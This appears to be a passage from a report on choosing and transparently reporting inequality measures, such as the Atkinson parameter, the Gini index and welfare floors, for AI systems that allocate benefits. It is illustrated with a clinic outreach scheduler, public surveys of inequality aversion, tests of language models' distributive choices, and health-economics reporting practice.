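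The loss was larger where people disagreed more. It was 16 per cent in a dataset on allocating kidneys, where people mostly wanted the same things to different degrees, and 42 per cent in one on moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, where they often wanted opposite things.

A welfare floor is a more direct way to protect people who would lose. The developer maximises total welfare but requires that nobody's welfare fall below a chosen level. With a floor of 0, nobody does worse than under random answers. Maximising the total with a floor is equivalent to maximising a weighted total that gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below the floor. Raising the floor to the highest level that everyone can reach at once turns the method into maximin, with the total as a tie-breaker.

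In the example with ten people, random answers give each of the six 1.5 units and each of the four 2.5. A floor at those levels forces the model to give detailed answers exactly half the time, because any change hurts one of the two groups. This keeps the total at 19 and eliminates the 3-unit gain over random answers. If the floor lets each person lose up to 0.25 units, the model can give detailed answers 75 per cent of the time, which raises the total to 20.5. A floor may reduce the total much less for a real model, which answers many kinds of question and can make up for a person's loss on one with a gain on another.

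On the Community Alignment data, the floors kept everyone at or above the chosen level, but average welfare fell as the floor rose. Wojtowicz and colleagues report that most of this loss came from a few people with unusual preferences. Removing one of them from the data raised everybody else's welfare, because the model no longer had to meet that person's floor. This is a practical example of the objection to maximin, since a few people can lower the welfare of more than two thousand others. But without the floor, the people it protects would have been better off with random answers, so they have a serious complaint too.

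A floor of 0 also avoids some of the difficulty of comparing strengths of preference between people. Whether someone does better or worse than under random answers depends on the relative strengths of their own preferences, not on the scale of their benefits. The developer still needs a common scale for the total they maximise above the floor.

These results depend on a simplified model of what people want. Wojtowicz and colleagues described the answers with 15 features, and their model predicted about 75 per cent of choices it had not seen. Someone who appears to gain may therefore care about something the features leave out. Allowing for curved preferences made little difference to the total. If preferences were curved, a system that treated them as linear would lose about 4 per cent of the achievable welfare on this dataset.

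### Asking or guessing

A model can also reduce inequality between users by asking what they want, but each question takes up the user's time. *When to Ask a Question* measures a user's benefit as the number of details the model gets right without asking about them. Suppose an email has ten such details, 95 per cent of users want the standard version of all ten, and the other 5 per cent want the opposite. If the model guesses the standard version, most users get 10 and the minority get 0, for an average of 9.5. If it asks about one detail, it learns which type of user it has and gets the other nine right, so everyone gets 9.

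A developer who maximises the average should have the AI guess, while one who uses maximin should have it ask. The switch comes at ε = 0.51 on the Atkinson scale. In the paper's fuller model, users also differ at random from others of their type, so one question may not be enough to identify the type. Again, the AI asks more questions as aversion to inequality increases, and its answers vary more because it relies less on what the majority wants.

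## Choosing an index and its parameter

The clinic should choose A if ε is below about 2.25 and D if it is above, but the benefit profiles don't determine the right value of ε. A developer can choose ε using principles, public surveys, or an AI model's judgements. Principles take the least effort to apply and can narrow the choice, while surveys can provide a numerical estimate. Language models have so far given answers too unstable to use.

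### Starting from required properties

Suppose the clinic has four requirements. The score must distinguish between policies even when some neighbourhoods get nothing. People unaffected by a decision should not influence it. Each district should be able to compute its own score, and the clinic should be able to combine these into a score for the city. Finally, every neighbourhood must get at least 5 units, the minimum for safe treatment.

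| Score | Works if someone gets 0 | Ignores bystanders | Combines from district scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average × (1 − Gini) | Yes | No | No |
| Equally distributed equivalent (EDE), ε below 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EDE, ε of 1 or more | No | Yes, unless the bystander has 0 | Yes |
| Maximin | No | No | Yes |
| Leximin | Yes | Yes | No |

Only the EDE with ε below 1 meets the first three requirements. To combine district scores, the clinic applies the same formula to them and weights each by population. None of these scores guarantees anyone 5 units, so the clinic has to add that minimum as a constraint.

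The minimum has the largest effect on the decision. It rules out A, which gives one neighbourhood only 4 units, and B, which gives one only 3. D beats E at every ε, so the choice is between C, which ranks higher when ε is below 0.65, and D, which ranks higher above that. The minimum also rules out the zeros that were the reason for keeping ε below 1, so the clinic can consider higher values, and D beats C at all of them. The clinic should choose C only if it would require at least 64 per cent of a leaky transfer to reach a recipient with half as much as the giver.

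If the safe minimum were 4 units, A would be allowed again and would win at any ε below 2.25. Whether the minimum is 4 or 5 is a much easier question than the right value of ε, because doctors can investigate it.

An advantage of this method is that other people can examine and dispute the reason for each requirement. However, the requirements usually select a family of measures without fixing its parameter, and reasonable people reject some of the requirements. Someone who thinks relative deprivation matters would drop the second requirement, and then only the need for district scores would exclude the Gini.

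### Estimating ε from trade-off questions

Few people could state their own ε, so researchers infer it from choices. Robson, Asaria and colleagues (2016), in *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England*, told respondents that the richest fifth of people in England could expect 74 years in full health and the poorest fifth 62. Respondents then answered seven questions, each a choice between two government programmes. Programme A always added 7 years for the richest and 3 for the poorest. Programme B added 3 years for the richest and 8 for the poorest in the first question, and its gain for the poorest shrank with each question.

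Someone who prefers B when the poorest gain 4 years, but A when they gain 3, is roughly indifferent when they gain 3.5. Programme A then leaves the two groups with 65 and 81 years, and B leaves them with 65.5 and 77. The two outcomes have the same EDE when ε is 10.95, the median among the 244 people whose answers Robson and colleagues analysed. At that value, a small gain for the poorest fifth counts about seven times as much as the same gain for the richest fifth.

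An estimate like this can change a real decision. Robson and colleagues applied theirs to two ways of reminding people in England to attend bowel cancer screening. A reminder for everyone would produce 4,000 years of healthy life per 100,000 people, and one aimed at the most deprived would produce 3,850. The targeted reminder is the better choice when ε is above 8, and their survey estimate is higher than that.

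The clinic should not simply copy the figure of 10.95. If one neighbourhood has half as much as another under the clinic's policies, that figure would give it about 2,000 times the weight. In the health survey, the same figure gives only seven times the weight because the two life expectancies differ by less than a fifth.

Suppose every neighbourhood starts with 70 healthy years and each unit of outreach adds a tenth of a year. If the clinic applies ε = 10.95 to the resulting lifetimes, A has the higher EDE, at 71.35 years against 70.99 for D, but D has the higher EDE if the clinic applies the same ε to the units of outreach. A developer can therefore use a published ε only with the same kind of benefit and the same zero point as the survey it came from.

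### How much the estimates vary

Even studies of the same kind of benefit disagree widely. *How averse are the UK general public to inequalities in health* reviews 15 British studies. Eight found aversion to health inequality, two found none and five had mixed results. The weight on a gain to the less healthy group ranged from 1, which means no priority, to 166. The highest estimate of ε was 28.9, much higher than Robson and colleagues' own. They suggest several reasons for the difference, including that the study with the higher figure used face-to-face interviews, which may have encouraged answers that sounded fair.

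Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson (2026), in *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US*, used nearly the same questions and found a median ε of 9.1. That appears to match the result for England, but the median describes few respondents. Of the 965 people surveyed, only 440 gave answers consistent enough to classify, and only 35 of those were in the median category. Another 132 chose Programme A every time, and 154 chose B every time.

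Shimamoto and colleagues acknowledge that some of these people may have clicked the same button repeatedly to finish quickly. Among the 104 who spent at least 15 minutes on the survey, not counting its three-minute video, the median answer corresponds to an ε of about 4.5. The same answer from English respondents would have reversed the screening decision.

The method also cannot represent the people who always chose B. In the last question, B gave the poorest 2 years instead of 3 and the richest 3 instead of 7, so it was worse for both groups. No value of ε fits this preference, which is called levelling down. Among the classified Americans, 41 per cent chose B in at least one question where it was worse for one group and better for neither, as did 27 per cent of the English respondents. A developer who fits an Atkinson function to such a survey either leaves these people out or treats them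 as holding a view they rejected.

In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) asked about life satisfaction instead of health. They recruited 300 people in the UK and analysed 297 responses. Participants imagined being a policymaker choosing between giving everyone the same quality of life and adopting a policy that would make most people's lives better and some people's worse. They would live under the policy too, without knowing in advance whether they would gain or lose. The researchers lowered the share of people who would be worse off until the participant accepted the unequal policy.

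In questions that did not involve deaths, 87 per cent of participants were averse to inequality, and their aversion did not correlate significantly with their politics. The study reports individual utility curves, not a value of ε. Participants also faced similar gambles with their own lives, and 73 per cent were more averse to inequality in society than to personal risk. A developer who infers ε from attitudes to risk, as the veil of ignorance suggests, would therefore underestimate how averse most of these people are to inequality.

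Vague questions cause a different error. Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021), in *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, describe German surveys in which people in the east seemed to want more redistribution than people in the west. Both groups wanted the same level of inequality, but the easterners believed existing inequality was higher. Asking patients whether a scheduler should "do more for the worst off" has the same flaw, because the answer depends on what they think the scheduler already does. Showing them complete benefit profiles and asking which they prefer is better.

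### When people reject the transfer principle

Estimating ε assumes that people accept the transfer principle, and many don't. In *Measurement of Income Inequality*, Amiel and Cowell (1992) tested this by asking students numerical and verbal questions. They found that neither the transfer principle nor decomposability, which links inequality within groups to overall inequality, was universally accepted. Jancewicz's *Measurement of income inequality re-examined* (2016) reports that their research eventually covered 1,108 students in the United States, Britain, Israel and Germany, and that many of the answers were puzzling or inconsistent.

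Aymeric and Magdalou (2024), in *Does the Gini index represent*, found a similar result in a larger test that asked a representative sample of 1,028 people in France to compare pairs of income distributions. To see why someone might reject the principle, suppose four people have incomes of 1, 2, 5 and 6, and one unit moves from the third person to the second. The incomes become 1, 3, 4 and 6, which is more equal by every index that obeys the principle. But the poorest person is now further behind the only other poor person, and the richest has contributed nothing.

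Respondents agreed with the transfer principle in only 38 per cent of the numerical comparisons. Agreement rose to 62 per cent for transfers in which everyone poorer than a recipient gained as much and everyone richer than a donor gave as much. Some of the disagreement came from misunderstanding, because agreement was higher, at 52 and 67 per cent, among respondents who answered four test questions correctly. Even their answers conflicted in nearly half of the comparisons with the transfer principle, which the Gini, Theil and Atkinson indices all obey.

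A developer who takes these objections seriously has less reason to rely on Lorenz comparisons. The argument that A is better than B starts with a transfer of one unit from B's second-lowest neighbourhood to its lowest. Someone who thinks all the richer neighbourhoods should contribute too can reject that step, so the clinic could no longer dismiss B on those grounds. The case for D over E is unaffected, because it involves no transfers.

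The objections also affect the choice of index family. Aymeric and Magdalou cite a proof that a sum with one term per person, such as the one behind the Atkinson index, cannot accept the more demanding transfers while rejecting the ordinary ones. A function with weights based on rank can do this. An extended Gini function fitted the answers better than such a sum for 70 per cent of participants, and the median participant's weights were very close to those of the ordinary Gini. This gives some support for using the ordinary Gini as a compromise, although it described most individuals poorly.

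A survey cannot show that the transfer principle is wrong because, as Schokkaert and Tarroux write, majority support doesn't make a view of justice correct. They add that philosophers and economists should not rely only on their own intuitions either, since these may reflect the experience of highly educated people with high incomes. The French answers are a good reason to check whether a policy helps the nearly worst off while leaving the worst off behind, but a weaker reason to abandon the principle, because support for it rose with understanding.

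### Turning many answers into one number

One objection to surveys is that averaging people's answers is itself a distributive choice. Suppose five people's answers imply ε values of 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 10. The clinic would choose A if it used the median, which is 2, but D if it used the mean, which is 3.3. It could also ask what share of a leaky transfer each person would require to reach the recipient when the giver has twice as much as the recipient, and average those shares. The average is 32 per cent, which corresponds to an ε of about 1.7, so the clinic would again choose A.

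The same problem appears in real data. Average life satisfaction in the UK is 7.45 out of 10. Cooper and colleagues calculated what level would be as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. It was 6.53 when they averaged people's utility curves and 5.69 when they used the median curve. Before combining the curves, they rescaled each one to give everyone equal "voting" power, which is another choice about how much each person's preferences count.

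No neutral average exists, but some methods are easier to justify than others. Robson and colleagues used the median because anyone who cares only about the worst off has an infinite ε, and one such person would make the mean infinite. When two policies have one switching value, the median ε also selects the policy that most respondents prefer. Majority rule can be justified without taking any view about inequality, because it counts each person's judgement once. But it ignores how strongly people hold their views, and on a question as divisive as the American one, it leaves a large minority with a policy they reject.

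Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe (2024), in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, avoid choosing one parameter for everybody. In their framework, participants report how much they value the items on offer and also how much they dislike inequality. Each participant i has this objective:

vᵢ = uᵢ − αᵢIᵢ⁺ − βᵢIᵢ⁻

Here uᵢ is the participant's own benefit. Iᵢ⁺ is the sum of how far they fall behind each person who has more, divided by the number of other people, and Iᵢ⁻ is the same for how far they are ahead of each person who has less. Each participant has their own weights, αᵢ and βᵢ. The system then maximises the sum of everyone's vᵢ instead of the sum of benefits.

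Shirali and colleagues prove that the resulting loss in total benefit grows at most in proportion to the level of inequality aversion, however many people take part. One unlucky person can fare much worse, because their benefit can shrink by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of participants.

This gives participants real influence, but the designer still sets its limits. If all five neighbourhoods report the same weights, the sum for A is 70 − 27(α + β), and for D it is 50 − 10(α + β). Shirali and colleagues study mild aversion, with both weights below one half. Within that range A always wins, and its lead over D is smallest as both weights approach one half, where A's score approaches 43 and D's approaches 40. At higher weights B wins, and then E, so D, the policy that is best for the worst off, never wins, however averse to inequality the neighbourhoods say they are.

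### Asking a language model

A developer might instead ask the AI system which distributions it prefers. Becquey and colleagues designed a way to do this for harms, which they score with a power mean whose exponent p is at least 1. In each question, the model chooses between two outcomes whose ranking depends on p. For example, harms of 10 and 10 are better than harms of 2 and 16 if p is above about 1.35, so the model's answer rules out every value on one side of that threshold. Each further question narrows the range, and the search found a value in about ten questions on average and never needed more than 25.

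Becquey and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Scout. In a disaster-relief scenario, all four ended up nearly utilitarian when the search for p began at 1. When it began at the opposite extreme, where only the largest harm counts, they tended to be more egalitarian. If a model had a stable p, the starting point would not affect the result. The researchers suspect that the models were agreeing with whatever position the first questions implied. A developer could therefore get a utilitarian or an egalitarian answer by choosing where to start. Even a stable p would not translate directly into ε, because this p applies to harms, while the formula p = 1 − ε applies to benefits.

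The form of the question also changes the answer. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro on ten allocation problems that people had answered in a 2007 study. In one problem, 33 per cent of people proposed the only perfectly equal allocation. GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did.

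When the models could pick an allocation from a list instead of building one, GPT-4o chose the perfectly equal allocation more than 60 per cent of the time in each of five problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose it more than 70 per cent of the time in all but one, while Gemini and Llama almost never did. The models' explanations suggest that the results changed because, when they build an allocation themselves, they tend to hand out items one at a time to people who value them highly, which rarely ends in equality.

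Choosing the equal option is not always a sign of good judgement. In one of the five problems, the options included an allocation that gave two people 35 each and another that gave one person 45 and the other 65. GPT-4o mostly chose the equal one, which leaves both people with less. Matching people's preference for equality in such a case also means copying their willingness to level down.

Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026), in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, compared models with formal criteria over tens of thousands of allocation problems. They told GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to divide items fairly, without defining "fairly". The models achieved 92 to 94 per cent of the highest possible total benefit. They did much worse on a test of envy, which checks whether anyone would prefer another person's bundle even with one item removed. On a scale where 100 per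 cent means that nobody would, the models averaged between 17 and 36 per cent. An ordinary algorithm that maximises Nash welfare scored 100 per cent on the same scale and achieved 86 per cent of the highest possible total benefit.

Defining the envy test in the prompt helped a little, but the models still chose allocations that failed it when those had a higher total. When Cookson and colleagues stated the same test as a pure mathematics problem, without mentioning fairness or allocation, GPT-4o and Gemini stopped doing this, but Claude still favoured the total. Newer models have replaced all of those tested in these three studies and may behave differently. But even a perfectly consistent model's choices would only reflect the preferences its training produced, and a developer would still need a reason to adopt them. It is more promising to use a model to carry out an objective that somebody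 else has chosen and stated precisely.

### Weighing several measures

A developer who remains unsure could give some weight to several indices, most simply by averaging them. The average of the Gini and Theil indices is 0.114 for D, 0.116 for B and 0.126 for C, so D ranks first, although B ranks first on the Gini index and C on the Theil index. D is a sensible compromise because it ranks second on both, but the result depends on the scales of the two indices, which are unrelated to how plausible each index is.

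Averaging EDEs is better because they are all in units of benefit. Suppose the clinic is two-thirds confident in ε = 1 and one-third confident in maximin. A has an EDE of 11.7 at ε = 1 and a lowest benefit of 4, which gives a weighted average of 9.1. D has an EDE of 9.4 and a lowest benefit of 8, which gives 8.9, so A ranks first. The clinic could instead score each policy by its share of the best result available under each view. A gets 100 per cent under ε = 1 and 50 per cent under maximin, while D gets 81 and 100 per cent. The weighted averages are 83 per cent for A and 87 per cent for D, so D ranks first.

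Weighing several measures therefore replaces the choice of one ε with choices about how much confidence to place in each view and how to put the views on a common scale. It is still useful when the same policy wins under every reasonable combination of these choices. When the winner varies, as it does here, the calculation can make an unresolved disagreement look like a precise answer.

### Who should choose

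Each method leaves some decisions to whoever runs it, so it matters who that is. If the developer chooses, the choice will be technically competent and the same for every customer. But the developer may know nothing about local needs, and a default can determine the outcome without anyone noticing. If the scheduler's software came with ε set to 0.5 and no minimum, every clinic with these five options would choose A.

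The clinic, as the deployer, knows what the visits are for and must answer to patients, funders and regulators. Unlike a software company, it can decide that 5 units is the minimum for safe treatment. But it also has an interest in results that look good in an annual report, where a total of 70 looks better than 50.

The people affected have the strongest claim to be heard, because they bear the consequences. But letting them vote on the outcome may not help the worst off, whom inequality aversion is meant to protect. If the neighbourhoods keep the same order under both policies, four of the five get more under A than under D and only the worst-off gets less, so a vote based on self-interest would favour A four to one.

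Asking people to judge before they know which neighbourhood is theirs reduces this problem but creates another. Schokkaert and Tarroux report that people express different preferences behind a veil of ignorance than they do as an impartial planner, so whoever writes the questionnaire influences the result by choosing which position respondents take. They also observe that a democracy can hardly put a theory of justice into practice, even a correct one, without enough public support.

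Dividing the decision is probably best for a public service. The clinic, or the health authority above it, should set the minimum and choose ε, because it has a public mandate and people can hold it to account. Before it does so, patients from every neighbourhood, including the worst off, should compare the actual benefit profiles and be able to challenge the minimum. The developer should make ε a required setting with no default, so that the software cannot run until someone with the authority to choose the value has set and disclosed it.

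## Reporting how far the decision depends on the index

If the health authority publishes only ε, patients learn which value it chose but not whether another value would have changed their care. To know that, they also need to see the policies the clinic rejected and the value of ε at which its decision would have switched. The developer can put this on one page, and the authority can add who chose ε and why. Here is such a report for the clinic, assuming the authority chose ε = 3.

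| Item | The clinic's entry |
|---|---|
| Benefit | Units of outreach care that a neighbourhood can expect in a year, counted from 0 |
| Who counts | Five neighbourhoods of equal size, which together make up the city |
| Benefit profiles | A: 4, 10, 12, 16, 28. B: 3, 11, 12, 12, 12. C: 5, 8, 10, 12, 15. D: 8, 8, 8, 8, 18. E: 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 |
| Minimum | None. A minimum of 5 would rule out A and B |
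| Dominated policies | B, because A beats it, and E, because D beats it |
| Winner under each measure | A by total benefit, by average × (1 − Gini), and at ε = 1 and 2. D at ε = 3 and by maximin |
| Switching value | A wins below an ε of about 2.25, D above it |
| Cost of a wrong choice | D reaches at least 71% of the best available welfare at every ε. A can fall to 50% |
| Sampling error | If A's lowest benefit is really between 3.6 and 4.4, the switching value is between about 2.0 and 2.6 |
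| Decision | D, because ε = 3 |
| Who chose ε, when and why | The health authority, in March, before the scheduler had produced any profiles. Patients on its panel would accept a transfer to someone with half as much if an eighth of it arrived |

A critic can now dispute a particular line. Someone who thinks the transfer is worthwhile only if at least a quarter of it arrives has an ε of 2, which favours A. The sampling error matters at that ε, because the switching value could be as low as 2. It doesn't matter at ε = 3, where D wins for every switching value in the range.

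A report on a system that serves 50,000 patients can't list every patient's benefit, but it can give the average benefit for each tenth of them. These averages can hide patients who get nothing. If the worst-off tenth averages 4, every patient in it might get 4, or half might get 8 and the other half nothing. The report should therefore also include the number of patients who get nothing, and the developer should compute the welfare scores from individual data.

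### What a single Gini figure leaves out

If the clinic had published only the Gini index of D, 0.160, a reader who knew that B scores 0.152 might have concluded that the clinic had passed over a slightly fairer policy. The reader would not have learned that the lowest neighbourhood gets 3 under B and 8 under D, or that the clinic turned down a total of 70 for a total of 50, which is the strongest complaint against the decision. Publishing the Gini index of every policy would not help much, because E has the best score and the lowest total.

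National figures can mislead in the same way. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Income Inequality Down Due to Drops in Real Incomes at the Middle* (2023) reported that American income inequality fell in 2022 for the first time since 2007. It fell mainly because real incomes dropped in the middle and at the top. Anyone who saw only the lower inequality figure might have assumed that poorer households had gained.

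### The cost of choosing under the wrong ε

A switching value shows where the decision changes, but not how much worse the wrong policy would be. The table therefore gives each policy's equally distributed equivalent (EDE) as a share of the best EDE available at the same ε, the measure Kim and colleagues use for portfolios.

| ε | EDE of A | EDE of D | A's share of the best | D's share of the best |
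|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.0 | 10.0 | 100% | 71% |
| 1 | 11.7 | 9.4 | 100% | 81% |
| 2 | 9.4 | 9.0 | 100% | 96% |
| 3 | 7.7 | 8.7 | 88% | 100% |
| 5 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 70% | 100% |
| 10 | 4.8 | 8.2 | 58% | 100% |
| Maximin | 4.0 | 8.0 | 50% | 100% |

When ε is close to the switching value, choosing the wrong policy loses little welfare. An authority that chose D when the right ε was 2 would lose 4 per cent of the achievable welfare. The worst-off neighbourhood would still get twice as much under D as under A, so a small loss in the welfare score doesn't mean the two policies affect people similarly.

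D is the safer choice by this measure, but that assumes every ε is possible and losses are measured as proportions. If the authority can rule out values above about 4.8 but nothing lower, A has the smaller worst-case loss. In units of benefit, the worst-case losses are equal, because D is 4 units behind A at ε = 0 and A is 4 units behind D under maximin. The report should give losses both as proportions and in units of benefit.

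The shares also depend on which policies the developer found. When training can't reach the true optimum, Kim and colleagues compare each policy with the best one their algorithm produced. If the clinic's scheduler had failed to find a policy that gives every neighbourhood 10, D's true share under maximin would be 80 per cent, not 100.

### How health economists report it

Distributional cost-effectiveness analysis (DCEA) is the closest precedent. It estimates how much health each social group would gain or lose from a programme, including the health lost when the programme takes money from other care. In *Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, Asaria, Griffin and Cookson (2015) apply the method to the bowel cancer screening reminders for which Robson and colleagues later used their survey estimate. They compare four options: no screening, the existing screening programme, the programme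 with a reminder for everyone, and the programme with a reminder aimed mainly at deprived areas.

Not screening was the most equal option on all 11 inequality measures. People in richer areas take up screening more often, so the programme widens the gap in health. Yet every group is at least as healthy with screening and the universal reminder as without screening. A reader who saw only the 11 measures would find that they all ranked cancelling a programme that prevents deaths as the most equal choice. Reporting more indices therefore doesn't make up for leaving out the benefits themselves.

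Asaria and colleagues avoid this mistake by first using dominance tests to rule out two options, no screening and the existing programme. For the two reminders that remain, they report the switching value, an ε of 8, and how much total health is lost by choosing the targeted reminder, about 1,000 years of healthy life. The clinic's equivalent of that loss is the 20 units of care it gives up by choosing D.

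They also tested assumptions unrelated to the index. If the least healthy group lost all the care that screening displaces, the universal reminder ranked first at ε = 1, the existing programme at ε = 7 and no screening at ε = 30. If the healthiest group lost it, the targeted reminder ranked first at both 7 and 30. The clinic's nurses may also have to drop other work for outreach visits, so the clinic's profiles should subtract whatever patients lose as a result.

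Another table varies which health differences count as unfair. The targeted reminder never wins if differences between richer and poorer areas count as fair. If they count as unfair, it wins at ε = 30 but not at 1 or 7. Those three values alone show that the decision switches between 7 and 30, but not whether the survey estimate is above or below the switching point.

Published studies follow this model only in part. Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 28 of them in *Methodological heterogeneity and equity challenges of distributional cost-effectiveness analysis in healthcare*. Of these, 20 used the Atkinson index, 6 used more than one index, and 15 varied the inequality-aversion parameter. *Efficiency and equity of community-based falls prevention pathways* is an example of good practice because it reports results at several levels of aversion to both relative and absolute inequality.

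None of the 28 studies reported an analysis plan, which is an item on the CHEERS 2022 checklist for economic evaluations, though ten of them came out before the checklist. According to *Incorporating healthcare access and equity in economic evaluations*, CHEERS also suggests that researchers describe how they assess trade-offs between equity and efficiency. These trade-offs arose in only six of the studies Yuan and colleagues reviewed, while 24 found an intervention that was good value and also reduced inequality. When one option is better on both counts, a short report is enough.

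NICE, which advises the National Health Service in England on which treatments to fund, asks for the profile but not the welfare function. Its *Support document* (2025) tells companies that submit a DCEA to show the health gained, the health displaced and the net result for each fifth of the population, ranked by deprivation. The main analysis assumes that each fifth bears an equal share of the displaced care, but companies must also show the results if the most deprived fifth bears 22 or 24 per cent. They report descriptive measures of inequality, such as gaps and ratios, but may not apply inequality-aversion weights.

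According to a letter by Sreeram Ramagopalan quoted in Healthcare Economist's *HTA Inequality* (2025), the reason is that NICE does not consider the evidence for such weights robust enough. The wide spread of survey estimates supports that view. But descriptive measures involve value judgements too. Among the clinic's three policies with a total of 50, B has the smallest gap between top and bottom (9 units, against 10 for C and D), while D has the smallest ratio (2.25, against 3 for C and 4 for B).

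NICE leaves the final trade-off to a committee. Its manual, which NICE's *Modular update* quotes, lets the committee be more flexible about cost-effectiveness if a treatment has a substantial effect on health inequalities, but the committee must explain why. This works for a few large decisions a year. A committee can't review every one of the thousands of small decisions a scheduler makes, so the scheduler needs an explicit rule and a report on that rule.

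Companies may not meet reporting requirements even when these are published. NICE's *Monitoring and implementation of the health inequalities modular update* (2026) found only two company submissions that included a distributional cost-effectiveness analysis and that committees had already discussed in public. The committee reviewing one of them, for the cancer drug pembrolizumab, criticised its limited reporting of assumptions and lack of sensitivity analyses.

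### Official statistics, appraisal and composite scores

Statistical agencies routinely publish several inequality measures. The UK's Office for National Statistics reports four besides the Gini, including the top 1 per cent's share of income. *Households below average income series* (2025), a guide to another set of official UK figures, says its range of measures captures different aspects of changes in living standards. The measures often agree, and in the financial year ending in 2025 the difference between two of them was too small to matter. The Gini fell by 0.2 percentage points to 32.7 per cent, while the ratio between the average incomes of the richest and poorest fifths stayed at 5.6, according to the Office for National Statistics' *Average household income, UK*.

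Three articles on American income inequality in 2024 reported different trends, depending on the measure and survey they used. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported no significant change in the Gini. The New Republic's *Income Inequality Is Going in the Wrong Direction Again* reported that income at the 90th percentile had risen by 4.2 per cent, while incomes in the middle and at the bottom had only kept pace with inflation. The Republic's *Income inequality dipped and fewer people moved* used a larger survey by the same agency and reported that inequality had fallen.

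*Household income hits record, but lower earners lose ground* (Contreras, 2026) reports another gain at the top in 2025, when income at the 90th percentile rose by 1.7 per cent and income at the 10th did not change significantly. Readers can look for the Gini and other measures in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Historical Income Tables*. An agency can publish all these measures without choosing between them because it doesn't have to act on them. The clinic has to make a decision, so it must also say which measure determined it.

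Governments that weight costs and benefits by income have to make that choice. The 2022 edition of the Green Book, the UK Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, suggested a value equivalent to ε = 1.3, so that a pound counts about two and a half times as much for someone with half the income. The US government's 2023 guidance on regulatory analysis, which the Trump administration withdrew in 2025, used 1.4. Both values would select A for the clinic. But they describe how much money matters to people with different incomes, so the clinic would need a separate argument for applying them to units of care.

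Another useful practice comes from composite indicators, which combine many measures into one score. In *Measuring What Matters*, Mushkani scores AI developers on how far affected people can shape their systems. Each developer gets a single score and a range, with missing evidence counted as zero at the bottom of the range and as full marks at the top. Mushkani also tests how stable the ranking is when the weights change or when one of the index's four components is dropped.

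The range of possible scores can matter more than the score itself. In the pilot, OpenAI scored 0.32 with evidence on about 40 per cent of indicators, and Anthropic scored 0.20 with evidence on about 28 per cent. If the missing evidence were spread evenly over the four components, OpenAI's score could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.73 and Anthropic's from 0.06 to 0.78, so their order could easily reverse. A clinic with poor data on one neighbourhood could similarly report a range for each policy, using the lowest and highest plausible benefit for that neighbourhood.

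### What AI documentation asks for

Existing rules for documenting AI systems call for developers to name and justify their metrics, but not to show which decision would rank best under another metric. The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, recommends documenting the metrics used in testing, reassessing whether they are appropriate, and evaluating fairness and bias. A clinic could follow all of these recommendations using only the Gini index.

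Model cards are short documents that developers publish with a model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, who proposed them in 2019, asked developers to state which performance measures they report and why they chose those over others. That explanation comes close to what the clinic needs, but a developer can give it without calculating any results under the other measures. Under Mushkani's index, developers earn credit for cards that cover topics such as purpose, data sources, limitations and results for subgroups. The choice of metric isn't on that list, so a developer could earn full credit for a card that doesn't explain the choice.

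The EU AI Act goes furthest, requiring the technical documentation for a high-risk system to explain what the system is designed to optimise, the reasons for key design choices, and why the performance metrics are appropriate. An inequality index in a training objective is clearly part of what the system is designed to optimise. But a developer could comply by stating that the scheduler maximises the average times (1 − Gini) and giving a reason, without mentioning that D wins above an ε of 2.25. The requirement also applies only to high-risk systems, and an outreach scheduler may not be one.

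The completed report could be an annex to any of these documents. It needs no new data, since a developer who has computed the profiles can fill in every line except the last from a spreadsheet.

### Selective reporting

If developers don't have to report the alternatives, they can try several measures and publish the one that makes a favoured policy look best. Researchers call this fairness hacking, after p-hacking, in which a scientist varies an analysis until the result is statistically significant. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023) shows that fairness hacking is possible even without changing the measure.

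Their example is a model that predicts who has public health insurance in the United States. They kept one fairness measure throughout, based on how much the model's rates of true and false positives differ between racial groups, but varied which people they included and how they grouped them. An evaluator can treat minorities separately or as a single group, keep or drop small groups, and test the model on everyone or on a subset such as the residents of Los Angeles. These options combine into 28 ways of scoring the same model, and the scores differed greatly.

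As a remedy, Simson and colleagues propose multiverse analysis, which psychologists developed after many published findings failed to replicate. The analyst lists the reasonable options for each decision, computes the result for every combination, and reports all the results instead of one. A further statistical step identifies which decisions affect the results most. Simson and colleagues also applied the method to nine decisions about how to build the model, which produced 61,440 combinations.

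A small multiverse is enough for the clinic. Suppose the budget allows only B, C and D, and the developer wants to report which is most equal. The developer can choose which index to use, whether to use a different scale that adds 10 to every benefit, and whether to include a sixth neighbourhood that gets 8 units (18 on the new scale) under every policy. The table gives the most equal policy for each of the 12 combinations.

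| Index | Five neighbourhoods | Five, with 10 added | Six neighbourhoods | Six, with 10 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini | B | B | D | D |
| Theil | C | C | C | C |
| Atkinson, ε = 1 | D | C | D | C |

A developer could therefore present any of the three as the most equal, and each claim would be arithmetically correct. C wins in six combinations, D in four and B in two, but these counts should not decide which is most equal, because they depend on which combinations are included. Adding 10 makes no sense for units of care, and without the columns that do this, D wins three times, C twice and B once. An analyst can also manipulate a multiverse analysis by including implausible options, so the report has to justify its grid.

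Fixing the measures in advance removes much of this freedom. If the authority records ε = 3 before anyone has seen the profiles, the authority can't have picked that value because it favours D. Some health researchers already publish such plans. *Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Among at Risk Populations*, a protocol for a DCEA, names the Atkinson index for relative inequality and the Kolm index for absolute inequality. The clinic's plan must fix ε as well as the index, because moving ε from 2 to 3 changes the decision. It must also fix the zero point, the people who count, the period, and the alternative measures the report will include.

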